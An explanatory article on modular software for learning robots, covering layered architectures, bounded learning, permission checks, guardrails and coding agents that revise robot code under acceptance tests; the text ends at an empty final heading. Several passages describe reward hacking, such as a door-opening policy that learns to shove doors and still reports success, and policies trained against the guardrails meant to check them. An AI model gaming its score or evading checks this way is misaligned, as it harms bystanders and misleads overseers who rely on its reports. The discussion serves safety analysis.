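# Modular task code for autonomous robots: does it limit unforeseen bugs in learned behaviour?

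## The three levels and the claim made for them

Modular task code divides an autonomous robot's software into units that each do one job, and restricts how one unit may affect another. For robots that learn, the proposal has three levels. Motor functions, at the bottom, each make the body do one thing. Above them are task modules, reusable units that each achieve one result by calling motor functions. Robotics papers also call these skills or behaviours. The mission layer at the top holds the robot's objectives and constraints and chooses which task module runs. Under "bounded learning", learning may change only the units that the designers have opened to it. Proponents claim that this lets a robot keep improving while staying predictable.

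The idea has several sources. By the early 1970s, software engineers were arguing that programs should be divided into modules, and by the 1980s, robot builders were layering their controllers. People who now build learning robots have adopted both practices for their own reasons.

### A robot that delivers medicines

Robots already run errands in hospitals. Moxi, a wheeled robot that fetches medicines and linen and calls lifts itself, works at about 25 American hospitals, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Relay Robotics' robots also call lifts, and they open electronic doors (*BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots*, 2026). In August, Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a version with a model that learns from the whole fleet's experience. The company says the model improves with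 every deployment.

A simpler, invented robot has the motor functions *drive*, *turn* and *grip*, and the task modules *open door*, *ride lift* and *hand over tray*. Its mission is to deliver medicines by nine o'clock and never enter an operating theatre. On a normal morning, the mission layer checks the time against the delivery list and selects *ride lift*. That module calls *turn* to face the lift, *drive* to enter it, and *drive* again when the doors open on the right floor. It then reports success, and the mission layer selects *open door*. The code for *ride lift* doesn't refer to medicines or the nine o'clock deadline, and the code for *drive* doesn't refer to lifts.

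Stanford University's *Robot System Architectures*, a set of course notes, illustrates a similar division with an office mail robot. If the robot meets a locked door, its lowest level reports the failure to the level above, which decides what to do next. The notes add that the division among the levels is often quite blurred in practice.

Designers have to score both parts of the mission, completing the task and obeying the rules, because a delivery robot that never leaves the pharmacy also never breaks the rule about the operating theatre. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report that they had scored rule violations but not completed work when they put a safety filter between a simulated robot's learned modules and its motors. The filter cut violations by 98 to 100% on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding whole actions, and the robot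 completed none of the six tasks.

### Modules, interfaces and coupling

*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defined a module as a block of program statements that other parts of the program can call by name, preferably with its own private variables. A module's interface is the stated set of inputs, outputs and conditions through which it may affect another module. For a module called *open door*, the input is which door to open and the output is success or failure. The interface should also give an entry condition (the robot faces the door with an empty gripper) and an exit condition (the robot is through the door with its arm folded).

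Coupling is the degree to which one part of a program depends on others. It rises quickly when modules share data instead of passing it through their interfaces. Stevens and colleagues counted the paths along which an error or a change can travel when M modules share N items of data:

N × M × (M − 1)

Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths. If the delivery robot grew to ten task modules around the same 25 variables, it would have 2,250. Stevens and colleagues worried about what they called ripple effects, in which a change in one place causes an error in another, repairing that error causes another error, and so on.

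A monolith is a program without enforced internal boundaries, so any part of it may depend on any other. Learned software can be a monolith too. A policy is a rule, usually a learned one, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. End-to-end learning trains a single policy to turn sensor input directly into motor commands. In a delivery robot trained this way, one policy would turn camera images into wheel and gripper commands for the whole errand, and no engineer could identify the part that handles riding the lift. *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots* (Wulfmeier, 2018) gives the usual reasons why roboticists divide their software: reuse, easier testing, separate responsibilities and interpretability.

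Modular code can also include learned behaviour. A designer can put a learned policy inside the open door module, let it choose the arm movements from camera images, and keep the rest of the robot's software as ordinary code. Most of the argument about bounded learning concerns such mixed robots.

### What a module should hide

A program divided into modules can still behave like a monolith. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic explanation. It compares two designs for a small indexing program, which takes lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way, and prints the results in alphabetical order. The first design had separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. In the second, each module hid one design decision that was likely to change. For example, only one module contained the details of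 how the computer stored the lines.

Both designs work, but if somebody changes the storage format, every module in the step-by-step design has to change because each one reads the stored lines directly. In the other design, only the storage module has to change. Parnas concluded that designers should start from a list of difficult or changeable decisions and design each module to hide one of them from the others. He supported this with a worked example and a class project, and described the gain in comprehensibility as his subjective judgment.

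By this principle, open door should hide how the hospital's doors open. If the hospital replaces its handles with doors that answer a radio signal, the programmers rewrite open door and nothing else. But Parnas also warned that it is almost always wrong to divide a program into modules along its flowchart, and "open door, ride lift, hand over tray" looks very much like the flowchart of an errand. If ride lift reads the arm angles that open door left in memory, the two are one module despite their separate names.

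He also pointed out that a program can have either a hierarchy or a clean division into modules without the other. In a hierarchy, upper parts use lower parts and never the reverse. So a diagram showing a robot's three levels is no evidence that learning in one module won't affect the next one.

### Three sources of unforeseen bugs

An unforeseen bug is behaviour that the designers neither intended nor predicted. The delivery robot can produce one in three ways, and modular code affects each differently.

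A coding fault can be confined to a single module. The "hand over tray" module should open the gripper once a sensor shows that the nurse has taken the weight. If a programmer writes the comparison the wrong way round, the gripper opens while the robot is still carrying the full load. Testing the module on its own would find this fault in minutes.

Interaction bugs appear only when parts that each work alone are combined. Suppose the "open door" module finishes with the robot's arm still stretched out, which does no harm in a corridor, but the "ride lift" module was written for a robot with its arm folded. Each module passes its own tests, but when one runs after the other, the lift doors close on the arm. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects real cases from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework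 in which separate programs exchange messages. One mistyped channel name can leave a component waiting for data that never comes. In a worse case, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it had hit an obstacle.

The remaining source is a learned policy that passes its training test but does something unwanted, even though no line of code is faulty. Suppose the designers train the policy inside "open door" in simulation and score it on how soon the door's sensor reads "open". Turning the handle takes eight seconds, but driving the robot's base into the door takes two, so training favours the shove. The shove passes every test, but it could injure a nurse standing behind the door once the robot is in use.

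Researchers call this reward hacking, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the score is wrong from cases in which the training environment leaves too much unspecified, but describes the line between them as fuzzy. The shoving robot fits both categories, because its score ignored force and the simulated hospital had nobody behind its doors.

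*CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy for a drawer task that initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs that used Robometer, a learned model that scores the robot's attempts. In five other runs, which used the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose at least as much but wrong-object failures did not change. The rate of wrong-object failures differed by about 9 percentage points between the two sets of runs, so the extra failures came from Robometer's scoring and not from training itself.

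A module boundary cannot prevent the shove and can only limit what else the same training alters. Catching the shove requires a better test, because an agent keeps any behaviour that passes its acceptance test, a general rule stated in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the programs that judge robot behaviour, suggests scoring each policy twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a panel of checkers not used in its training. For open door, a force sensor on the test door would be enough.

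### Four claims that evidence can test

"Modular code keeps a learning robot predictable" runs together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that learning cannot spread beyond its module. Qin and colleagues argue that each module has its own parameters, so updating one capability does not affect the others. This holds for the parameters almost by construction, but less clearly for behaviour. After retraining, the open door module may leave the robot 30 centimetres closer to the wall than before. The ride lift module's code has not changed, but it now starts from a position that testing never covered. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) finds that earlier work on robot skill libraries never formalised the question of what happens to existing combinations of skills when one skill changes.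 *RoboRSI* (2026), a system that revises a robot's skills as code, allows for part of the problem. A patch may change only the units chosen for that round of revision, and if an interface has to change, every unit that calls it is first added to the set. The strong form of the claim fails if retraining one module changes how well the robot performs the next one.

Another claimed benefit is that engineers can test small units more fully. If three task modules each face 20 distinct situations, testing them separately takes 60 cases. If the behaviour of each may depend on the state of the other two, full coverage takes 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) proves a related result for one family of robot controllers. Changing a module in these controllers has no wider effects than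 changing a single action, so engineers can check the changed module alone. The saving depends on the interface listing everything that matters, and the example of the outstretched arm shows how easily an item can be left out. Learned modules are harder to test because a tester can only sample their behaviour. Qin and colleagues built a gate that compares each retrained module with the one in service. It rejected all twelve of the faulty versions they planted, a rate that they say its calibration nearly guaranteed, but it also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones.

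Modularity is also supposed to make repair easier. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook in which Gauthier and Pont promise that engineers will be able to trace errors to specific modules and so search less code. In a learning robot, if the mission layer is fixed and only "open door" has a new version this week, engineers would know to check "open door" first when the robot starts hitting doors. If the claim is right, people should find and fix faults faster in divided programs, which an experiment with programmers can measure. The claim looks weakest for interaction bugs, where each module works correctly on its own.

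The last claim is that the program stays understandable as it grows. Parnas expected engineers to be able to study a system one module at a time, and Stevens and colleagues expected a growing library to let them build more sophisticated programs with less new code. Whether the program stays understandable also depends on what the modules contain. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, compares several things that roboticists call a skill and finds that only skills stored as code are inspectable, adaptable and composable at once. If the open door module contains a learned policy, engineers can read the module's interface but not the policy's inner workings. A robot with forty such modules might be hard to understand even if the connections between them are very clear.

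### The case against boundaries

The opposing claim is that dividing a program into modules moves faults to the interfaces and reduces performance. Chen and colleagues note that failures in robots often appear at the boundaries between components, and splitting a program creates more of them. Three modules have six possible ordered hand-offs, and ten have ninety. Splitting "open door" into "approach", "grasp" and "pull" would make each piece simpler to test, but would add hand-offs where one module could leave the arm outstretched when the next begins.

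Parnas conceded that his preferred design would run more slowly if programmers implemented it in the obvious way, because control passes between modules so often. For learning robots, the larger worry is that training modules separately may miss improvements that span several steps. A policy trained on the whole errand could learn to leave each doorway already lined up with the lift, but nothing in the training of a separate doorway module would encourage this. Wulfmeier cites the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling's question, "What structure can we build in that does not obstruct learning?"

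A result from Qin and colleagues partly supports the opponents. They compared one policy for a whole simulated task with four policies that took turns on a fixed timer, using the same amount of training. Among episodes in which the robot reached the goal position, it was still holding that position at the end in 73% with the single policy and 2% with the four rotating policies. But each of the four was a whole-task policy under a different label, not a policy for one part of the task, and the timer had replaced the exit condition that should have decided when one handed over to the next. When the researchers restored that condition, the result improved in every run. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against boundaries without exit conditions, but we can learn little from it about well-drawn ones.

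Qin and colleagues no longer defend modules on grounds of task performance. They now argue only that the parts of a working robot change on different schedules. Engineers retrain the grasping model when a new gripper arrives and the navigation software when somebody remaps the building. In the hospital, new door handles and a new wing will come in different months, and each will require retraining in a robot that is already carrying medicines.

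## Designs that separate motor functions, tasks and missions

Engineers have built many systems that separate motor functions, tasks and missions. These systems differ in where they keep the mission, what information their levels can exchange, and whether any part can learn.

### A submarine with a chain of command

*The Rational Behavior Model* (Byrnes, 1993), from the Naval Postgraduate School, describes one of the strictest versions of this separation. It organises the software of a small unmanned submarine like the crew of a manned one.

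The execution level, at the bottom, contains the motor functions, which are control loops that steer, dive, set the speed and hold position. They run on a fixed clock and keep the vehicle stable even when no orders arrive from above. The tactical level contains the task modules, which Byrnes wrote as software objects with names such as navigator, engineer and weapons officer. An object named after the officer of the deck receives every order from above and passes the work to the others. The strategic level, which corresponds to the captain, holds the mission as a set of logical rules and does no numerical calculation.

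Very little passes between the levels. The strategic level can send the tactical level a command, such as to begin a search, or a true-or-false question. It then waits for the reply. The tactical level can't send commands upward, and it reports a change only when the strategic level asks. The tactical level sends the execution level numbers, such as a heading or a depth, and gets sensor data back.

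Byrnes kept this channel narrow because he expected that mission planners would not be programmers. They had to be able to read and change the mission without touching the code below. He also used a different kind of programming language for each level, which makes it harder for mission logic to end up in the lower levels. However, the languages had no ready-made way to call one another, so the interfaces between them had to be custom-built.

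The execution level acts without orders only when the submarine is about to hit something, and it then keeps control until conditions return to normal. The mission rules therefore have to allow for orders that the vehicle did not carry out. A hospital robot needs the same exception, because it should stop for a trolley without checking its delivery list first.

People wrote the code at all three levels, so bounded learning would be an addition to this design. A learned policy would fit most naturally inside a tactical object, where the narrow channel would stop it from altering the mission rules. The worst error it could send upward would be reporting "true" when the correct value was "false".

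### A mission that people can test before launch

In the 1993 design, a program searched through the mission rules to find the next action. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes missions for the same architecture as finite state machines, which are fixed lists of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is one goal, and the mission leaves that state only when the level below reports that the goal has succeeded or failed.

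In their example, the submarine searches area A. If the search fails, it goes straight to area B. If the search succeeds, it takes a sample in area A, then goes to area B if the sampling succeeds or home if it fails. After searching area B, it goes to meet another vehicle in area C and then goes home, whether or not the search and the meeting succeed.

A person can simulate this mission at a keyboard. The program outputs each goal, and the tester types yes or no to say whether it worked. There are only 18 possible combinations of successes and failures, so one tester could try them all in a morning.

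This works only if the mission has no loops and is reasonably small. If a delivery robot waits for the next lift whenever one is full, its mission has a loop and therefore an unlimited number of paths. To avoid the loop, its designers would have to write "first try", "second try" and "return to pharmacy" as separate states.

Brutzman and colleagues attach rules to the goals too, such as staying outside a hazardous area, and treat a violation as a failed goal. They also suggest a third outcome, so that the record shows whether a vehicle couldn't do the job or wasn't allowed to. Part of their purpose is legal, because an officer who has tested every path can approve the orders and reasonably accept responsibility for errors in them.

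But the tester at the keyboard supplies the answers that the tactical level would supply at sea, so the rehearsal can show that the mission responds correctly to each report, but not that the reports are true. Suppose *open door* has learned to shove doors open. It reports success, the mission layer moves to the next state, and all the rehearsed paths are still correct. The group also ran the mission in a physics simulator with the lower levels working, which could expose such a fault. But a simulator can only sample the situations that a vehicle might meet, so this test is not exhaustive.

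### Layers without a captain

Byrnes was arguing partly against the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Brooks divided the robot's software into layers that are each a complete behaviour, instead of into ranks. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the one above makes it explore. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so a robot with only the lowest layer works.

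A higher layer takes over by replacing the signals that enter parts of a lower layer or blocking the signals that leave them, while the lower layer keeps running. No layer holds the mission, there is no central model of the world, and the 1986 design did not include learning.

This makes the robot hard to disable, because it still avoids people if the exploring layer crashes. But Byrnes objected that the robot's overall behaviour emerges from competition between simple behaviours, and that the mission logic is scattered across the layers, which makes the software hard to modify. To keep such a robot out of the operating theatre, a designer would have to find every layer that could take it there and make sure something overrides each one.

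Subsumption also seems poorly suited to bounded learning. The higher layers read and replace signals inside the lower ones, so they depend on how those layers work internally as well as on their outputs. If the wandering layer learned a new way to use those signals, the exploring layer could fail even though nobody had changed it.

Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) described a compromise that several robotics groups had reached separately. Gat sorted software by what it has to remember. The controller runs fast feedback loops with little or no memory. The sequencer tracks what has happened and chooses which behaviour to run next. The deliberator plans ahead, which is slow.

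In Gat's account, the deliberator can give the sequencer a plan or just answer its queries. In the second case, the sequencer in the middle layer controls the robot and the deliberator in the top layer advises it, which is the reverse of Byrnes's arrangement. The delivery robot could keep driving towards the nearest lift while the deliberator worked out whether another lift would be quicker. Gat also wanted each behaviour to detect its own failures so that the sequencer could try something else. This is harder with learned behaviour, because a policy that has learned to shove doors has no basis for classing the shove as a failure.

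### A module with its own memory

In behaviour-oriented design, which Joanna Bryson set out in her doctoral thesis, *Intelligence by Design* (2001), learning takes place within the modules. The modules determine how the robot does things, and a separate plan determines when. Each module contains its actions, the sensing those actions need, its own memory, and a learning method suited to that memory. People write the plan, which ranks the robot's goals by priority and does not learn.

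The delivery robot's *ride lift* module might store the average waiting time for each lift at each hour and update it after every trip. Its *open door* module might contain a policy trained on camera images. The two modules don't need to share a memory format or learning algorithm, and neither can write to the other's memory.

Bryson divided code into modules according to the information each one has to store. Two actions that depend on the same learned information probably belong in the same module. Designers can use this rule instead of dividing a program by the steps in its flowchart, which Parnas warned against. *Open door* and *ride lift* should be separate modules because they depend on different learned information, and the order in which the robot uses them doesn't affect the division.

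The choice of learning method also limits what can go wrong. If a robot learns only the average waiting time for each lift, a large error may make it choose the slower lift but cannot make it shove a door, whereas a neural network that controls both the arm and the wheels can learn to shove. A designer who wants predictable learning should therefore give each module only as much freedom as it needs. This is hard for modules such as *open door*, which use learning because it can find new movements.

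### Missions, tasks and skills as units of measurement

*The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hierarchy to collect and score robot data, not to control a robot. A mission is a repeatable challenge with a stated objective, setting, constraints, scoring and set of permitted robots. A task is one objective within the mission, such as transporting or docking. A skill is a reusable capability that tasks draw on, such as approaching, aligning, grasping or recovering from an error. By these definitions, *open door* is a task that uses several skills.

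The scoring follows the same division. The researchers give a table-setting mission an overall score, but also record placement error and grip stability for each skill. If a retrained robot starts failing the mission, these figures should help them find which skill got worse.

Retraining a reusable skill can change every task that uses it, even when the learning is confined to that skill. Suppose *open door* and *ride lift* both call one learned skill, *align*, to line the robot up with an opening. Engineers retrain *align* because the robot keeps scraping door frames, and this also changes how the robot enters lifts. Giving each task its own copy of *align* would avoid this, but engineers would have to train and test each copy separately.

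Haddadin and colleagues run three training grounds at their university in Abu Dhabi, for household, marine and energy work. They have not yet tested whether data collected this way makes robots learn better.

### AEROS and its permission check

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's abilities as packages that people can install and remove, like apps on a phone. One program, the agent, holds the robot's memory, its model of the world and its planner, and makes all the decisions. Each package contains skills, any models they need, and a list of permissions. A runtime layer sits between the packages and the hardware.

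The robot works in a loop. The agent reads the sensors, plans the remaining steps and requests a skill from an installed package. The runtime checks the request against its rules and, if it passes, sends commands to the motors.

A package declares what it needs, such as the camera or the gripper, but it can't grant itself permissions. The runtime applies rules the operator has set, so the same package could have more freedom in a warehouse than in a hospital. The paper calls these rules "policies", but people write them, and they are unrelated to learned policies. The runtime also logs every blocked action with the name of the package responsible, which gives engineers a starting point for finding the cause.

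Permissions give only coarse control over the shove. Denying *open door* the use of the wheels would help, but the module needs them to get through the doorway. AEROS checks permissions mainly when a skill starts. This check can establish that *open door* is allowed to use the wheels, but not that it will use them gently.

Qin and colleagues tested AEROS in eight experiments with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to make dumplings, clean a table and fetch an object, and the researchers made certain steps fail at random. The experiments included simplified versions of two established designs. One was a behaviour tree, which tries actions in a set order and retries those that fail. The other imitated ProgPrompt, a method in which a language model writes the robot's plan as a program, although here the plan came from fixed rules. The percentages are the share of simulated trials that succeeded,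 except in the row on the permission check.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Plan once, or again after every step | 70% and 100% |
| Recovery | No retry, one retry, or a retry and a recovery action | 49%, 79% and 100% |
| Permission check | 1,800 permitted and forbidden requests | Blocked every forbidden request and no permitted one |
| Other designs | Fixed sequence, behaviour tree, ProgPrompt style, AEROS | 67.7%, 92.7%, 92.7% and 100% |
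| Three tasks | Plan once, or again after every step | 51–72% and 100% |
| New package | Load the table-cleaning package while the robot is running | 100% |
| Removing parts | No permission check, no replanning, or no recovery | 100%, 94.3% and 91.7% |
| Failure rate | Raise the chance that a skill fails to 90% | AEROS 82.3%, behaviour tree and ProgPrompt style 27.7% |

Unequal numbers of tries weaken the comparison with other designs. The behaviour tree and the ProgPrompt imitation had three tries, while AEROS could replan up to ten times. If each try fails 90% of the time, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, almost exactly what those two designs scored. Ten tries would raise it to 65%, even without recovery actions. The researchers also left out the recovery branches that real behaviour trees can have. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from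 extra tries, which a programmer could also have given the other designs.

Qin and colleagues point out that the permission check's perfect score follows from the way they wrote the rules, and that the test only confirms that they programmed the rules correctly. Removing the check made no difference to task success because those trials included no attempts at a forbidden action.

The experiments show that researchers can build and run this design, and add a package without restarting the robot. They provide almost no evidence about unforeseen bugs, because the researchers chose the failures in advance and set how often each would occur. They also don't test bounded learning, since the paper leaves learned skills in packages to future work. Byrnes concluded from simulations of one submarine that his design made programs more reliable and easier to modify, but a successful mission doesn't show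 how many bugs a different design would have had. To find that out, researchers would have to build the same robot with each design, make the same changes to both, and count the unforeseen bugs.

### A guardrail between the learned parts and the motors

AEROS checks whether a skill may run. While the skill is running, a runtime guardrail also checks what the robot is about to do. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a guardrail for robots that use foundation models, large models trained on very broad data.

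Their guardrail has a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitoring layer estimates risk from what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. The decision gate checks each plan before the robot starts it. If the plan looks dangerous or inappropriate, the gate blocks it and triggers a new plan or a question to the user. The action gate checks the motor commands and can slow the robot, change its path or stop it. Every command must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors.

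The two gates catch different mistakes. A filter that only prevents collisions cannot detect that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous. A language model that reviews plans might detect this, but it would be too slow to stop an arm already swinging towards someone.

Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no parameters, and as little training data as possible, with the models it checks, because shared parts can produce shared mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 plans, and a checker misses one danger in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one plan in 100,000 is both dangerous and approved. But if both use the same vision model and it mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, the planner will propose driving through and the checker will approve the plan. In the worst case, the checker approves every dangerous plan, and the rate rises to one in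 1,000.

They admit that this independence is hard to achieve when the guardrail itself uses a foundation model, because models from different companies may share much of their training data. A simple force limit or distance sensor avoids this problem, but it can only enforce rules that somebody thought to write down.

A strict guardrail can also stop the robot from doing its job, as the safety filter did when it left every simulated task unfinished. Kim and colleagues prefer to adjust an action rather than forbid it. In their hypothetical example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. Their guardrail would make it keep 1 metre from the child instead of 0.3 metres, slow down, and go to a counter farther away.

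They also suggest training the learned parts to stop proposing actions that the gates will reject. This would reduce interruptions, but it could undermine the gates as a guardrail because the policies would be trained against them. The robot would still need a separate check that is never used to train its policies.

### One delivery through the levels

Suppose the hospital robot combines these ideas. Its mission layer is a finite state machine that people have fully tested. It has a permission check and a guardrail, and learning may change only *open door* and the waiting times stored in *ride lift*.

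At 8:40, the mission layer sends *ride lift* a single command to go to the third floor. The permission check confirms that this module may use the wheels. *Ride lift* calls *turn* and then *drive*, and the motor functions convert these calls into wheel speeds. When a porter steps out of a side room, the action gate slows the robot until he has passed. Slowing down doesn't require the mission layer, so it receives no message about the porter.

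The lift is full, so *ride lift* reports failure. The mission layer moves to its retry state, and the second try succeeds. *Ride lift* then updates its average waiting time for that lift at that hour, and nothing else in the robot has changed.

The mission layer calls *open door*, and the module's learned policy responds to the camera images by driving the robot's base at the door instead of reaching for the handle. The permission check doesn't stop this, because the module is allowed to use the wheels to get through the doorway. The decision gate doesn't stop it either, because it checked only the plan, which was to open the door. The action gate can still prevent the collision if someone has set a limit on speed or force near closed doors. If nobody has, and the robot's sensors can't detect the nurse on the other side, the robot knocks the door into the nurse.

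*Open door* then reports success, because the door is open. The mission layer starts *hand over tray*, as it did in every rehearsal, and the log records a normal delivery at 8:52.

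## Robots that rewrite their own task modules, and the checks on each change

So far, learning inside *open door* has meant training a policy on camera images. Robots can also learn by having a coding agent edit the text of a task module. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs with little human help. Engineers can read each edit line by line.

Suppose *open door* fails because the gripper slips off a wet handle. The robot's log records where the handle was, how wide the gripper opened and when the door stopped moving. The coding agent reads the log, concludes that the grip was too shallow, and changes the line that sets how far the fingers reach around the handle. The new version then runs on a set of simulated doors and replaces the old one if it passes.

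This loop starts only when something records a failure. When the robot knocked a door into a nurse, its log recorded a normal delivery, so a coding agent reading that log would have no reason to change the *open door* module.

The survey *Weights or Skills?*, by Jena and colleagues, ranks code-writing robots by how much of this loop they complete. The simplest systems write a program once and never revise it. More advanced ones revise programs after running them, save working code for later tasks, or compare several candidate programs. The survey places thirteen systems at the bottom, and only a few very recent ones revise, save and compare programs. Commercial products are further behind. The robot maker Unitree distributes skills through an online store, but each is a fixed movement that the robot plays back.

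### Limiting what one change can touch

A coding agent with access to the whole program could respond to a slipping gripper by editing the navigation code. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursia, which changes only one part of its shared code in each round of revision. The shared code consists of tools, such as one that locates objects; skills, which correspond to task modules; handoffs between skills; and verifiers, which check whether a step has worked. If the agent revises a tool, everything else stays fixed for that round, including the code that diagnoses failures.

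If handoffs between modules have their own code, the agent can fix interaction bugs such as the outstretched arm there, without editing the modules themselves. The handoff between *open door* and *ride lift*, for example, would check the arm first and, if necessary, fold it or stop the robot.

Every proposed change has to pass three checks. The generality check rejects shared code that names a particular test task or treats one object or scene as a special case. It also requires a documented source for each geometric constant, so the agent can't pass by typing in a distance that happens to suit one door. Mechanism tests then test the changed part. New vision code can be tested on old recordings, but a new movement needs a fresh run, because a recording can't show what a different controller would have done. Finally, Recursia runs the old and new versions from identical starting states and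 compares their success, any losses on other training tasks, and the resources they use.

The researchers let the agent revise its code on one set of simulated tasks, then froze the code and tested it on ten longer tasks with 50 starting states each. It succeeded in 28.4% of episodes when they moved the objects and 53.4% when they changed the task instructions. These figures were 5.8 and 15.1 percentage points higher than those for ASPIRE, an earlier system in which a coding agent debugs robot programs and saves what works.

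Recursia was also tested on a real robot arm, on three tasks with ten trials each. It succeeded in 20 of the 30 trials, compared with 8 for an agent that could update only a written document of advice. The largest difference was on a task where the arm had to put a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl, so the second step depended on where the first had left the bowl. Recursia succeeded in all ten trials of this task and the other agent in two.

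Neither comparison isolates the effect of changing one part at a time. Measuring that would require giving the same agent the same tests but letting it edit anything. Over 18 rounds of revision, success on the longer tasks rose overall but fell between some rounds, even though each accepted change had passed its checks on the training tasks.

### A rule for accepting changes

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, state their acceptance rule as a formula. They had coding agents write a library of robot code, which then controls the robot without any AI model running. The agents' changes enter the library only if

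J(θ + Δ; V) ≥ J(θ; V) + ε

θ is the current code and Δ is the proposed change, so θ + Δ is the code after the change. V is a set of validation episodes for the task that the agent is trying to improve, and J counts how many of them succeed. ε is a margin for luck. Repeated runs of the same program can differ by one to three successes, so the researchers set ε at four. If the current *open door* module opens 15 of 30 test doors, a new version would have to open at least 19.

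This rule covers only the task that the agent is trying to improve. Another condition protects the other tasks:

B(θ + δ, o) = B(θ, o)

B is everything another task's program does when it receives observations o, and δ is an addition to the shared code. The condition requires that program to behave exactly as before in the cases that the library's unit tests cover. Unit tests are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code.

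The agents meet this condition mainly by leaving new options off by default. In one task, the robot had to lift an object diagonally past the wall of a basket. The agent added a lift direction to the shared grasping function but kept vertical as the default, so other tasks run the same code as before. The same method could help with *align*, the skill that *open door* and *ride lift* share. The agent could add an option for narrow door frames that only *open door* switches on.

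However, the condition compares behaviour only for the same observations, so it doesn't cover what *ride lift* does when a new version of *open door* leaves the robot in a different position. This gap matters more in a hospital, where each module starts where the last one stopped, than in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where each task is a separate episode.

The researchers tested the library in simulation on 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 70.24% of episodes, compared with 31.38% for the next best system on the benchmark's leaderboard. After the agents added code for new tasks, success on older tasks whose own code had not changed went from 78.4% to 79.9%. The comparison could detect a change of about four points, so it rules out a large drop in success on the older tasks but not a small one.

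Hu and colleagues also write that their rules make each accepted step "non-decreasing", but in their records, validation success on a block-sweeping task rose from 0% to 60% at one update and fell to 50% at the next. The fall may have been due to chance, but it means the rules did not guarantee steady progress on every task.

The simulator also makes the task easier. Its makers publish the cameras' specifications and the exact shapes of the objects, and the code uses these as constants. The researchers call this a major limitation. Even with this help, the program failed to report the problem in 22% of the validation episodes in which something went wrong. During development, the agents could also check the program's measurements against the simulator's exact record of where everything was, which a hospital does not have.

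### Checking plans against written rules

Tests only cover the episodes that somebody runs. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, add a model checker, a program that searches every state a model of the system can reach for one that breaks a rule. They write the rules in temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "always" and "next". For example, one of the rules for a wheeled robot is

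G(people_observed → X stop)

G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so whenever the robot detects a person, it must stop at the next step. In VASO, each skill has these general rules, a rule for its own goal, a template for making plans, and a labelling function that translates sensor readings and commands into terms such as "people_observed".

VASO first checks whether a skill's own rule contradicts the general rules. For example, if the rule for *open door* required a run-up at 1 metre per second and a general rule capped speed at 0.5 metres per second, no plan could satisfy both, and a language model would have to rewrite the skill's rule. On the first attempt, 89% of generated skills passed this check, and 97% passed after one round of feedback.

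A language model then uses the skill to write a plan, and VASO converts the plan into a state machine for the model checker to search. If the checker finds a sequence of steps that breaks a rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample. VASO turns the counterexample into a short message naming the broken rule, and a language model uses the message to revise the skill. Later plans are written from the revised skill, so one counterexample can improve many of them.

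Yang and colleagues tested VASO with 11 rules for a wheeled robot and a drone, measuring compliance as the share of the rules that a plan satisfied. Compliance reached 97.2%, or 96.6% in a comparison with other planning methods. A rival method that used the checker's feedback to revise only a prompt levelled off at about 85%. On instructions the team had not used to improve the skills, compliance was between 92% and 100%, and the robots completed 80% to 96% of tasks. The team also ran skills on real robots, but the compliance figures come from checking plans and the completion figures from simulation.

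Compliance is averaged over rules, so a plan that breaks one rule in five still scores 80%. A hospital would need to block that plan even if the average across all plans were high.

The guarantee also depends on the labelling function, which a language model writes and nobody verifies. If the function labels a nurse behind a glass door as "nobody observed", the model checker can approve a plan that drives the robot into her. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can invalidate the guarantee. The language model may also revise the labelling function after a counterexample, which adds to the risk because a violation could disappear when the label changes, even if the plan is no safer. Freezing a labelling function that people have checked would prevent this. VASO also assumes that skills run one at a time, and proofs about combined modules need further assumptions.

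### When every program passes the tests

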